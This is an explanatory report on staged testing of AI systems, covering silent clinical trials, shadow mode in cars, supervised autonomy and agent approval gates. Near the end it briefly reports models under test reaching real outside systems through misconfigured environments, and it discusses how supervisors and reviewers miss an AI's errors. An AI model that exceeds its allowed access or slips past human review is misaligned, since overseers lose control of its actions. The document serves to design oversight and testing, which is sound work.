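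The researchers suspected three changes. The new patients were younger, averaging 35 weeks old instead of 61. More of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side, 42% compared with 36%. The original images were JPEG files, while the new ones were PNG files. Adding age and side to the model barely helped, but converting the new images to JPEG restored most of its performance. A version without age and side then did about as well, with AUCs of 0.84 and 0.92 in the two silent trials. The file format therefore explains nearly all of the failure, although Kwong and colleagues discuss all three changes as problems they corrected.

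The team needed a second silent trial because it had chosen the repair by testing several on the first trial's scans. The new trial used 711 scans from 202 other patients. It took place at the same hospital, so it is good evidence that the repair worked there but weaker evidence that it would work at other hospitals.

The subgroup results need more caution. Kwong and colleagues report that the final model detected more than 90% of obstructed kidneys in every group they could assess. The figure was 100% for children with swelling on both sides, but only one of their scans showed an obstructed kidney. It was also 100% for girls, based on six such scans.

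Testers can detect a fault this large early. With 20 obstructed kidneys and 57 others, the 95% interval around an AUC of 0.50 runs from about 0.35 to 0.65, so fewer than 80 independent scans would have been enough to rule out an AUC near 0.90. Testers should look for broken inputs in the first days, repair them, and only then count cases towards the stage gate.

### Twelve models of laboratory tests

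Smaller drops are more common and harder to explain. *DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023) describes software that lets researchers at Stanford run their own models on live patient records. The team tested it with 12 models that predict, when a clinician orders a blood test, whether the result will be abnormal. A hospital could use such predictions to discourage tests whose results are easy to guess. The models were trained on records from 2015 to 2021 and ran silently for five weeks from January 11, 2023.

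| Model | AUC on archived records | AUC in the silent run |
|---|---|---|
| Calcium | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Haemoglobin | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| White blood cells | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Sodium | 0.79 | 0.71 |

All 12 models did worse live. The drop averaged about 0.05, and was smallest for calcium and largest for sodium. A stage gate that allowed a drop of up to 0.03 would have stopped seven of them.

The models had learned from a research archive that is copied and reorganised several times before it reaches researchers, but in the silent run they took their inputs from the hospital's working database. Corbin and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the drop. Some inputs that the archive lists as available may not have been available when the clinician placed the order. The engineers may have matched some fields in the two databases imperfectly. The patients and their care may also have changed.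 For instance, the average age of patients having the magnesium test was 53 in the archive and 62 in the silent run.

Missing inputs are a plausible cause, because the models did better when more inputs were available and the number available differed between the archive and live use. The study did not measure how much each explanation contributed. Testers can find out by running the frozen model on the archived records of the silent-run patients once those records are available. If the AUC recovers, late or mismatched inputs were responsible, and if it stays low, the patients or their care have probably changed.

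Teams can also overlook a drop in performance when they haven't set a limit in advance. At Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, a model predicted whether children with heart conditions would stay more than three days. In *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, Rigny, Biggart and colleagues (2026) report an accuracy of 88% on the test set and 77.6% in a six-month silent run with 1,052 admissions. They call the results consistent, but the share of wrong predictions rose from 12% to 22%, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

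### How clinicians' suspicions get into the data

A silent run can also make a system look more useful than it is. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic patient records, released a model to warn of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports that the model had an AUC of 0.63 on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. That was substantially worse than Epic's own figure.

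Epic had developed the model on 405,000 patient encounters. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes Epic's reply that a higher alert threshold would reduce false positives and suit doctors and nurses better. It might, but it would not improve the AUC, which covers every possible threshold. Epic and the researchers also defined sepsis differently. One of the researchers, quoted in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, objected to Epic's definition because it relied on billing codes, though he did not think Epic's analysis was wrong. Across studies, AUCs for this first version ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

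One problem with the first version was that its inputs included antibiotic orders. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics at 2:00. The order raises the model's score at 2:15, and the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis at 5:00. The log shows a correct warning almost three hours early, but the doctor already suspected sepsis before the score rose.

Clinicians' suspicions also affect the labels. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) used a standard definition of sepsis that requires signs of organ failure, a culture of blood or another body fluid, and at least two doses of antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody noticed or treated doesn't count as a case. If the model warned about that patient, the study would record a false alarm, even though hospitals need this kind of warning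 most. To find such patients, testers need doctors to review a random sample of charts, including those of patients not treated for sepsis.

The 2026 study covered 227,091 encounters in four US health systems. Most of its results concern a second version of the model, which Epic released in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues first measured performance by counting only predictions made before the patient met the definition of sepsis. Then, to see whether the model predicted sepsis before clinicians suspected it, they counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, a body culture or a lactate test.

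| Second version of the model | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC before the definition was met | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUC before clinicians showed suspicion | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Median warning before the definition was met | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Median warning before clinicians showed suspicion | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |

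The AUC fell only slightly at each site, so most of the second version's performance did not depend on the clinicians' orders. The first version did less well against the clinicians. The warning times were less favourable in Oregon, where the median fell by two-thirds. Testers should report warning times as well as the AUC, because the AUC can stay high even when most of the warning time is lost.

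The comparison between versions is weakened because the second version was sending alerts during the study, while the first ran silently. An alert can lead a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders make the patient more likely to be recorded as a case of sepsis, which makes the alert look correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the second version's accuracy, although the rate of sepsis stayed close to its earlier level. Running both versions silently would have avoided the problem, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for care. The best time for a hospital to run such a system silently is therefore before staff start to rely on it.

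### What published silent trials measure

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (2026) searched for studies from 2015 to 2025 and included 75 of the 891 articles it found. Nearly all reported technical measures such as the AUC and the share of alerts that were correct. Far fewer checked the outputs against what clinicians at the site found about the patient, and the thoroughness of those checks varied greatly. The studies also paid relatively little attention to how people would use the system or what staff and patients thought of it.

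These questions can take little effort to ask. Kwong and colleagues gave families a questionnaire after clinic visits, and 68% of the 44 who answered supported the use of AI in their child's care. Some of the others worried that AI would replace contact with the doctor, and from this the team learned what it had to explain before a clinical trial.

No formal guidelines exist for silent trials, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). An international group called CANAIRI (the Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials) is developing some. McCradden, London and colleagues introduced the group in a commentary (*Artificial Intelligence, in context*, 2025), where they argue that hospitals should also use silent trials to choose alert thresholds, check for unfairness between local groups of patients, and see whether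 a system fits into people's work.

Melissa McCradden, who leads the group and co-wrote both the review and the kidney study, wants silent trials to become mandatory. The performance drops at Toronto and Stanford support her, since no test on archived records had revealed them. But a requirement alone could produce more trials that report little besides an AUC, so the guidance on what trials should include matters more. Small hospitals may also struggle to comply. Stanford's cloud computing for all 12 models cost less than $300, but the work needed data scientists, engineers, security staff and specialists in the records system.

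### Calibration during the silent run

A silent run is the best time to check whether the system's confidence matches its accuracy on live cases, because its advice has not yet changed any outcomes. If they don't match, the team can refit the confidence scores on the first part of the run and check them on the rest.

This check is necessary even when the AUC is good. After the Toronto team repaired the image format, the kidney model's AUC recovered to 0.85, but its threshold was too low for the new images. At the setting meant to catch 90% of obstructed kidneys, the model caught 98% and wrongly flagged about two-thirds of the others. Thresholds also differ between hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases with the second Epic model, Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14 and Emory needed 37, even though each had adjusted the model to its own patients. A hospital that copied another's threshold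 could get far too many alerts or miss far more cases than it expected.

Yan and colleagues recommend showing clinicians how each alert threshold would affect their work. In their hypothetical example, one threshold produces about 49 alerts a month and catches 75% of cases, while another produces seven and catches 19%. In a silent run, the team can replace such estimates with real counts.

Testers also have to decide what a correct alert is. At Michigan, 13% of the hospital stays that the Epic model flagged involved sepsis, which is the figure a doctor needs when deciding whom to put on a watch list. A nurse who has to respond at once needs to know how often an alert is soon followed by sepsis. When Wong, Currey and colleagues counted each score separately and looked only for sepsis within the next four hours, one alert in 69 was correct.

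Even a model that is perfectly calibrated in a silent run estimates risk under the care that patients already receive. Suppose 100 patients would each have a 40% chance of deteriorating without treatment. Doctors treat 60 of them, which halves their risk to 20%. On average, 28 of the 100 patients deteriorate, so a model that gives everyone a risk of 28% is perfectly calibrated. But a doctor who reads 28% as the risk without treatment, and withholds treatment because it seems low, exposes the patient to a risk of 40%. The people who receive the score need to know which risk it represents.

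### What shadow mode cannot show

A silent system has no effect on the world, so testers can't observe what its actions would cause. For example, an alert that sends a doctor to one patient also takes that doctor away from another. Off-policy evaluation can estimate some of these consequences, but only for actions that people already take. Testers also need live use to learn whether clinicians will follow the system's advice, ignore it or stop checking for themselves.

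The care patients receive also hides some of the outcomes testers need. If nurses notice a flagged patient's decline themselves and prevent it, the alert counts as false. In the kidney trial, "obstructed" meant that surgeons had decided to operate. Kwong and colleagues note that this decision can depend on the surgeon, the family and the guidelines of the time. If a surgeon operated on a kidney that would have recovered by itself, a model that correctly predicted recovery would be marked wrong.

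Some outcomes can no longer be observed once a system goes live. If clinicians used the predictions of Stanford's models to skip the most predictable tests, nobody would learn their results. Later evaluations would include only the harder cases, so the models would seem to have got worse. The silent run provides a complete set of results for comparison, at least until conditions change.

### Shadow mode in cars

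Carmakers can run new software silently in cars that customers are already driving. At an investor event in April 2019, Tesla described doing this with a network trained to predict when a car in the next lane was about to cut in. The cars sent back cases in which the network had predicted a cut-in that didn't happen or had missed one that did, and Tesla's engineers used them to retrain it. This task suits shadow mode well because the outcome is known within seconds and another driver's lane change doesn't depend on what the silent network predicts.

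Shadow mode can also measure how often an emergency braking system would brake unnecessarily. If the system would have braked hard but the driver kept going and nothing happened, it was probably a false alarm. A company needs 3 million miles without a false alarm to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is at most one per million miles (the rule of three). A fleet of 10,000 cars that each drive 30 miles a day covers that distance in ten days.

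Missed dangers are harder to count. When a pedestrian steps out and the driver brakes first, the danger passes, and the silent system may never need to react. Testers then can't tell from the log whether the system would have braked in time. For steering, shadow mode has the same weakness as any other open-loop test, because the human keeps the car in its lane. In 2015, Wachenfeld and Winner proposed a partial solution, which is to simulate what the automated system would have done in the car's actual situation. The simulation relies on assumptions about how other road users would have responded, which testers also have to check.

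Tesla's account comes from the manufacturer, and Wachenfeld and Winner proposed a method, so neither is independent evidence that good silent results lead to fewer crashes. An outside researcher could test this by comparing the faults predicted from a silent run of one software version with the faults that version showed once in control, but would need both sets of logs from the company. In a small comparison of this kind in medicine, CHARTwatch's AUC on the Toronto ward was only slightly lower in live use than in its silent run.

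### Withholding a correct alarm

During a silent run, a system may correctly predict that a patient is about to collapse without alerting anyone on the ward. The main justification for withholding predictions is that, at the start, nobody knows whether they are accurate. In the first kidney trial, for example, the system predicted that every child's kidney was obstructed. Patients also receive the same care as they would without the trial.

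This defence weakens as evidence accumulates. If a system would prevent two deaths a month, extending its silent run by six months would mean 12 preventable deaths. Nobody can know that figure from the silent run alone, but a team with strong interim results should not keep waiting just because the run is scheduled to continue. It also should not stop as soon as the results look good, since that would make the statistics less reliable. The team can set dates for interim reviews in advance and require stronger evidence to end the run early than to end it on schedule.

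The hardest situation arises when a researcher sees an alarm while there is still time to help the patient. A team can avoid this by hiding predictions from everyone until the outcomes are known, but then nobody can use an alarm to help. Another option is to let a clinician outside the ward team see only alarms about immediate, treatable dangers, check the patient's record, and call the ward if the danger is real. This makes the trial less silent, and the team has to analyse those patients separately because the call may change what happens to them. For a condition that kills within hours, it is reasonable to accept losing some data. Such alarms would have made little sense for the kidney model, because doctors were already following these children with repeated scans.

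Whichever rule the team chooses, an ethics committee should approve it before the system makes its first prediction. Existing protections should stay on throughout. A hospital should not switch off its current alarms to get cleaner data, and a car that is silently testing new braking software should keep the approved emergency brake active.

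## Letting the system act under supervision

Testers can't see the effects of a system's actions in shadow mode, so at some point they have to let it act. They can reduce the harm from its mistakes by limiting what it may do and giving a person a way to stop it.

| Limit | For a car | For an agent that pays refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Place and time | A few mapped streets, in daylight | One product, in office hours |
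| Speed or authority | 15 km/h | $20 per refund, $500 per day |
| Reversible actions first | Slow manoeuvres it can break off halfway | Store credit that staff can cancel |
| Fallback | Brake to a stop if the camera fails | Pass the case to staff if a tool fails |
| Supervisor | A trained driver at the controls | An employee who approves each refund |
| Stopping rule | Any contact with a person | Any payment to the wrong customer |

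Ordinary software or hardware outside the learned policy should enforce the limits on the system's actions, because a policy that makes a mistake may also fail to follow its own rules. Testers also have to check the fallback by causing the failures it is meant to handle. If they disconnect the camera 60 times on a closed course and the car stops safely every time, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 5%, at 95% confidence, on how often the car would fail to stop safely after losing the camera in those conditions.

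### A van limited to 15 km/h

In *Sim2Real-AD*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) used two driving policies trained entirely in the CARLA simulator to drive a full-size electric van in Madison, Wisconsin. The policies could command speeds of up to 35 km/h, but a separate safety layer held the van to 15 km/h. This layer also limited sudden steering and kept the van within 0.8 metres of the lane's centre. The van braked if it left a set area, lost its camera feed or received an invalid command, and a safety driver could take over by turning the wheel.

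The speed cap gives the driver more time to react. In two seconds, a van travels about 8 metres at 15 km/h and 19 metres at 35 km/h. At the higher speed, it also has more than five times the energy in a collision.

The policies differed mainly in their training rewards. One reward compared single images with fixed descriptions of safe and dangerous driving. The other also used a vision-language model, which interprets images in words, to judge hazards over several frames. Neither policy needed such a model while driving. Each policy had 20 trials per task, and a trial did not count as a success if the driver stepped in to prevent a collision or traffic violation.

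| Out of 20 trials | Richer reward | Simpler reward |
|---|---|---|
| Followed another vehicle successfully | 18 | 14 |
| Passed an obstacle successfully | 16 | 5 |
| Handled a stop sign successfully | 15 | 2 |
| Driver intervened at the stop sign | 4 | 16 |

The gap at the stop sign is too large to be chance, though the gap in the first row could be. These results apply only to a slow van doing isolated tasks on one day. On much harder simulated routes with dense traffic, the better policy succeeded in only 8 of 30 runs. When Huang and colleagues replayed recorded images through this policy, it output speeds of about 32 km/h on a clear road and 30 km/h with a pedestrian ahead. The cap would have reduced both to 15 km/h. The policy slowed and stopped for a pedestrian in a live trial, but the trials can't show that it would do so in time from 35 km/h. Raising the cap would require new trials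 at the higher speed.

Testers should decide in advance what will end a series of trials. Suppose a team will accept interventions in up to 10% of trials. A system with an intervention rate of exactly 10% would need five or more interventions in 20 trials only about 4% of the time, so the team could stop at the fifth intervention. The policy with the simpler reward would probably have needed five interventions within seven trials at the stop sign. Some events, such as a supervisor failing to regain control, should end the series the first time they happen.

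### Learned agents in a fighter jet

The US defence research agency DARPA tested learned agents at much higher speeds in the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes the first flights, in December 2022. A safety pilot was on board, ready to take over, and the agents faced simulated opponents with simulated weapons. DARPA reported no major problems but some differences from the simulations. It had skipped a planned phase with smaller aircraft, saving a year or more, because engineers could test agents on a full-size jet with the safety pilot on board.

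The agents had learned to beat human pilots in simulations that at first had no rules against overloading the aircraft's structure. In such a simulation, an agent could win with maneuvers that would tear the wings off a real aircraft. The team added rules against this before the live flights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*.

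In 2023 an AI flew the X-62A in mock dogfights against F-16s with human pilots. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and then moved to attacks. The jets passed within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the safety pilots could disengage the AI independently but never needed to during the dogfights. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023.

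The pilots switched between agents across the 21 flights, and the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software along the way. Even if every flight had tested the same agent under the same conditions, 21 flights without a takeover would only show, with 95% confidence, that the takeover rate was below about 13% per flight. The flights are good evidence that a team can test learned agents in a fighter jet without an accident, but weak evidence of how often any one agent would need a pilot to take over.

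The agents also had an easier task than a human pilot. James Valpiani, who managed the programme that followed, told Aerospace America that the agents had "perfect" information and did not use live sensors. The next tests removed some of that advantage. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a real jet over eight X-62A flights, using a live infrared sensor. This is the manufacturer's own account, and it does not give the number of failed attempts.

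DARPA (2026) announced in July that an agent had flown a standard F-16 fitted with a conversion kit. The pilot can switch between human and AI control. On the first autonomous flight, a test pilot took off, handed over to the agent and took back control to land. The planned tests start with dogfighting and one-against-one exercises at increasing distances, then add more aircraft until four fly against four. Adding one difficulty at a time makes it easier to tell which one caused a failure.

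### What an intervention tells testers

The fighter pilots never intervened, but most supervisors do, and their interventions are hard to interpret. Suppose a car would cause a collision every 50,000 miles without a supervisor, and its supervisor takes over every 500 miles. In 100,000 miles, we would expect two collisions without the supervisor, but the log might show 200 interventions and no collisions. The number of collisions in the log would therefore understate the risk of letting the car drive unsupervised, and the number of interventions would overstate it.

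A cautious supervisor hides some real failures and also interrupts many events that would have ended well. For example, a car may slow down for a pedestrian near a crossing, and the operator may see that the pedestrian doesn't intend to cross, take over and speed up again. Slowing down was harmless, but the event still appears in the log as an intervention.

A supervisor who intervenes changes what the system does next. If a driver steers a drifting car back to the middle of its lane, testers never find out whether the car would have recovered or drifted further.

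### Waymo's simulations of what would have happened

Waymo's answer is to simulate the seconds after each intervention as if the operator had done nothing. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, describe the method:

1. Start the simulated car with the real car's position, speed and sensor data from just before the operator took over. Run the software version that was driving at the time.
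2. Check whether the simulated car's path overlaps with the recorded path of anyone else.
3. If it does, replace the other road user's recorded movement with a model of how a person would have braked or swerved. A driver behind a slowing car, for instance, would normally slow down too.
4. If the two still touch, estimate the severity from the speed, the angle and what the car hit.

Waymo used the old software version because its engineers had used the 2019 interventions to improve later versions. Testing a newer version on the same events would have made that version look better than it was.

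The data cover 6.1 million miles driven with operators in the Phoenix area in 2019 and 65,000 driverless miles between January 2019 and September 2020. They include 47 contacts, some as light as a pedestrian walking into a stopped car.

| Estimated severity | Real contacts | Simulated contacts |
|---|---|---|
| No injury expected | 14 | 16 |
| Some chance of injury, no airbag | 1 | 8 |
| Some chance of injury, airbag in at least one vehicle | 3 | 5 |

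None of the contacts was severe enough to make a life-threatening injury likely. Two of the simulated contacts also happened in reality, but the operator's intervention made them milder, so Waymo counted the worse simulated versions.

Counting only real contacts would have made the car look much safer than it was. Four real contacts carried some chance of injury, one in a driverless car and three in cars with operators on board. Simulations added 13 that the operators had prevented or made less severe. By this estimate, the cars with operators would have had about five times as many such contacts without them.

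Nearly all the contacts involved an error by another road user, including all eight in the airbag category. In the most severe simulated collision, a driver turned left across the Waymo car's path. These errors matter for deciding who was to blame, but a passenger can be hurt whoever caused the crash. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that when pedestrians or cyclists ran into stopped Waymo cars, the cars may have braked in a way those people didn't expect.

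### How far to trust the simulations

Schwall and colleagues call their simulations informative but not definitive, since another driver might have reacted better or worse. Their model produces one response to each situation, although real people vary. Suppose that in each of 20 cases, the following driver would have had a 10% chance of hitting the car without the intervention. A model of a typical driver would predict no collisions, but the expected number is two.

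The order of the steps may also bias the results in the car's favour. Waymo uses the human-response model only when the first simulation shows an overlap, so the model can remove a collision but never add one. When there is no overlap, the simulation keeps any swerve another driver made because of what the operator did.

The simulations leave out second impacts after a first collision. Waymo built and calibrated the human-response models itself, and outsiders can't rerun the simulations without them. The 6.1 million miles driven are too few to estimate the rate of severe injuries. The roads had speed limits of up to 45 mph, and the driverless cars did not operate in heavy rain or dust storms.

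The best check would be to compare the predictions with what happened once the operators left. At the combined rate of real and simulated contacts, 65,000 driverless miles should have produced about half a contact, and there was one. That is consistent with the prediction, but also with a much higher or lower rate. Waymo also extended the driverless period to include this collision, which makes the observed rate too high. Crash rates from the far larger driverless mileage since then are much better evidence.

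### Why intervention rates can't be compared between companies

More than 99.9% of Waymo's disengagements, meaning any switch out of automated driving, led to no simulated contact. At least 27 did, so there must have been more than 27,000 disengagements, or at least one every 226 miles or so. Simulated contacts occurred about once every 210,000 miles, so treating the disengagement rate as a failure rate would overstate failures by a factor of almost a thousand.

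Another company could publish a much lower disengagement figure by counting differently. Schwall and colleagues note that their definition of a disengagement is broader than the one in certain California rules, which covered only some safety-relevant disengagements. A company that seeks out difficult junctions will also have more interventions than one that repeats an easy route.

The takeover rate also depends on the instructions operators receive, even when companies use the same definition and drive the same streets. Suppose two companies run identical cars that get into real danger once every 10,000 miles. The first tells its operators to take over whenever they have doubts, and they take over ten times in that distance. The second tells them to wait until a collision seems likely, and they take over once. The second company's rate looks ten times better, but its operators have less time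 to prevent a crash. If regulators or investors reward low rates, companies have a reason to tell operators to wait.

A company can still use the rate to follow its own progress if it keeps the definition, routes and instructions the same. To compare companies, an outsider would need the recordings and a common method for estimating what would have happened next.

### The supervisor as part of the system

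A supervised test measures the machine and the person together. If a car gets into danger every 10,000 miles and its supervisor catches 95% of those cases, harm occurs every 200,000 miles. Suppose an update makes the car ten times safer, but problems are now so rare that the supervisor catches only half of them. Harm still occurs every 200,000 miles, so the test record would not show that the car had improved.

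Experiments show that people can fail at this job even while watching the road, so checking where a supervisor is looking is not enough. Victor and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, had drivers supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a bag in the road. Of 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the object while looking at it, despite reminders to pay attention and explicit warnings about the system's limits. Many apparently expected the car to avoid it.

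People can also be slow to take over. In a simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton (2017), *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, 26 drivers were free to resume control when they felt ready. They took between about 2 and 26 seconds, with a median of 4.6 seconds, or 6.1 if they had been reading. The drivers were not in danger, and people would probably react faster in an emergency. But a car at 35 mph covers about 70 metres in 4.6 seconds, so a fallback that waits for a distracted person may come too late.

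In March 2018, an Uber test car with a human operator killed a woman crossing the road with her bicycle in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software didn't correctly predict her path. The operator had been looking at her phone and looked up about one second before the crash. Some months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one.

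Waymo's operators work under stricter conditions. Schwall and colleagues report that Waymo selects people with good driving records, trains them, restricts their phone use and monitors them for drowsiness. The researchers expect these operators to avoid collisions better than ordinary drivers because they have nothing else to do. That may be true of a fresh, well-trained operator, but the test-track results are a reason to measure it.

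Testers can check whether a supervisor is still paying attention by causing safe, unannounced faults on a closed course, some of them late in a long shift, and recording how many the supervisor catches and how quickly. If the results get worse, they can shorten shifts or add a second person. DARPA has also studied how far pilots trust an agent by measuring their physical responses in the cockpit. A pilot who trusts the agent too much may take over too late.

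A good record under supervision doesn't show that the system is ready to work alone. Before removing the supervisor, a team needs an estimate of what the supervisor's interventions prevented and a fallback that works without a person. The team should then start again with tight limits.

### Nuro, Lucid and Uber in California

Uber's planned robotaxi service in the San Francisco Bay Area, which uses Lucid's cars and Nuro's driving system, is going through this transition. Engadget's *Uber and Lucid start testing fully driverless rides for their robotaxis* reports that the companies began testing with a driver behind the wheel in December 2025 and obtained a permit for driverless testing in California in May 2026. *Nuro approved to test its driverless Uber robotaxis on California roads* (Dent, 2026) also reports the permit.

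The companies have since started tests without a driver in Palo Alto, Mountain View, Los Altos and Sunnyvale. Employees are due to ride next, and the companies plan to open the service to the public in the first quarter of 2027 and expand to more Bay Area cities that year.

This order is sensible because the first people to ride without a driver work for the companies and the area is small. But Engadget's account gives dates for the stages and no results that would delay them. The permit, like California's minimum mileage, is only an entry requirement. It would be most useful for the companies to publish the number of dangerous events their operators prevented, how they estimated that number, and the limit they set for it before removing the operators.

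### Agents that draft or ask for approval

Language-model agents can work under similar limits. In draft-only operation, the agent writes a reply or a code change, and a person decides whether to use it. The agent cannot send or install anything itself. In approval-required operation, the agent prepares an action, and the software carries it out only after a person approves. A team might let the agent read records freely, require approval for refunds, and block it from deleting accounts.

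Controls should be built into the agent's permissions, because an account that can't pay more than $20 is a stronger control than an instruction not to exceed that amount. The reviewer should also see the exact action, including the recipient and the amount, because the agent's summary may leave out a mistake. If the agent changes anything after approval, the software should require a new approval.

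Asking a person to approve every action soon becomes useless. If an agent proposes 600 actions a day and each takes 30 seconds to check, reviewing them all takes five hours, and people start clicking "approve" without reading. It is better to require approval only for actions that are expensive or hard to undo.

Reviewers also tend to go along with a suggestion. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify breast scans with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists were correct about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%. These results don't predict how often a reviewer will miss a wrong refund, because they come from breast scans. But they show that even an expert's approval can be weak evidence that a suggestion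 is right.

Rejections, like a driver's interventions, leave out the errors that the supervisor misses. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 refunds, of which 50 are wrong, and the reviewer rejects 30 of those. The rejection rate is 3%, the error rate is 5%, and 20 customers receive the wrong refund. Testers can measure what reviewers miss by inserting proposals they know to be wrong, which the software blocks even if someone approves them. They should also have a second person check a random sample of approved actions without seeing the first decision.

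None of this helps if the agent can act through a channel that nobody is monitoring. In 2026 developers reported that models under test had reached real outside systems through misconfigured environments, so testers must check that the environment is isolated. Before the agent starts, they can try to reach an outside address from inside the environment, using every tool and credential the agent will have, and repeat the check whenever the configuration changes.

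## Comparing the system in live use and widening its release

A supervised run can show that a team can control a system, but not whether the system makes people better off, because nobody sees what would have happened to the same people without it. To measure the system's effect, testers need a comparison group that the system doesn't serve and that otherwise matches the served group in every way that matters.

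### Choosing what to randomise

| Design | When it is feasible | What can bias it |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise each case | Staff or software can easily switch the system on and off between cases | People apply what the system taught them to cases without it |
| Randomise staff or sites | People can't switch back and forth, but there are many of them | Chance leaves the groups unequal, or colleagues share the system's advice |
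| Introduce the system in stages, in random order | Everyone will get it, but not at once | Anything else that changes over the same months |
| Compare with outside records | Nobody can assign cases to the system | The records cover different places, people or definitions |

Randomising cases gives the most information per case. A company could randomly assign each customer to a refund agent or to its staff. It should assign customers rather than single messages, because a customer's second message depends on how the first one went. The groups can still affect each other. If the agent takes half of the queue, staff have more time for their own customers, and the comparison understates the agent's benefit.

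Randomising staff costs precision, because one clinician's patients resemble each other. With m patients per clinician and a correlation ρ between their outcomes, the team needs more patients by a factor of

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 90 patients per clinician, even a correlation of 0.006 between patients of the same clinician increases the variance of the estimate by a factor of about 1.5, so 9,000 patients provide about as much information as 6,000 independent ones.

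In a staggered introduction, 12 clinics might switch to the system two at a time, in random order, over six months. A flu wave during that period would reach clinics with and without the system, so comparing them within the same month helps separate the system's effect from the flu's. A simple before-and-after comparison would mix the two effects.

### A learned controller for balloons

What a team can test also depends on how often outcomes occur. *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning* (2020), by Bellemare and colleagues, describes an early controlled real-world test of a reinforcement-learning agent. The balloons belonged to Loon, a sister company of Google that used them to provide internet access. A balloon has no engine to push it sideways, so its controller has to move it up or down to find a wind blowing the right way.

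The agent had learned in simulation to keep a balloon within 50 km of a chosen point. In a 39-day comparison over the Pacific, its balloons were in range 79% of the time, compared with 72% for Loon's existing hand-designed controller. A balloon that drifts out of range does little harm, and every hour of flight adds data, so a few weeks were enough. But balloons in the same region share winds, so the flight hours were not independent, and 39 days can't cover every season.

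### Checking the results before the end

Testing repeatedly during a comparison and stopping at the first "significant" result raises the chance of a false alarm. Suppose the system makes no difference, and the team tests for one at the usual 5% level. A single test at the end has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the team instead tests after each fifth of the data and stops at the first significant result, the chance rises to about 14%. This is lower than the 23% for five tests on separate data because each test includes the data from the earlier ones.

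Sequential tests correct this by demanding stronger evidence at each look. The evidence is usually a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the system had no effect. Two standard sets of limits keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%:

| Look | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.016 | 0.023 |
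| 5 | 0.016 | 0.041 |

Pocock's limits make it easier to stop early. The O'Brien–Fleming limits allow an early stop only for an overwhelming result, but they leave the final test almost as sensitive as it would be without the earlier checks.

Software teams often want to check results after every case, and they can do so with a method based on Abraham Wald's work in the 1940s. Suppose a refund agent must be wrong less than 5% of the time, and the team expects an error rate of 2%. The team starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 0.98 / 0.95 after each correct refund and by 0.02 / 0.05 after each wrong one, and passes the agent when the score reaches 20. If the true error rate is 5% or more, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%, however often the team checks. An agent that makes no errors passes after 97 refunds, compared with 59 in a fixed-length test, and each error adds about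 30 more refunds.

Extending a finished trial because its result was disappointing counts as another look at the data. Teams can stop a trial for harm on weaker evidence than they require to stop it for benefit, since wrongly pausing a good system usually does less harm than continuing with a dangerous one.

### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi, staffed mostly by clinical officers, who are non-physicians with three years of training. In February 2024 it gave them AI Consult, a tool that uses a large language model to comment on a patient's record. Researchers have studied the tool with three increasingly demanding methods.

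Penda first audited 100 cases, 99 of which it could assess, and found no harmful advice. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, then had physicians review 1,469 records from July to September 2024. The physicians found harmful recommendations in 115 of them (7.8%), and 67 of those recommendations reached the final notes at least in part. In 118 cases, the tool's advice reduced a risk in the clinician's original notes. Follow-up found no patients hurt by the harmful advice.

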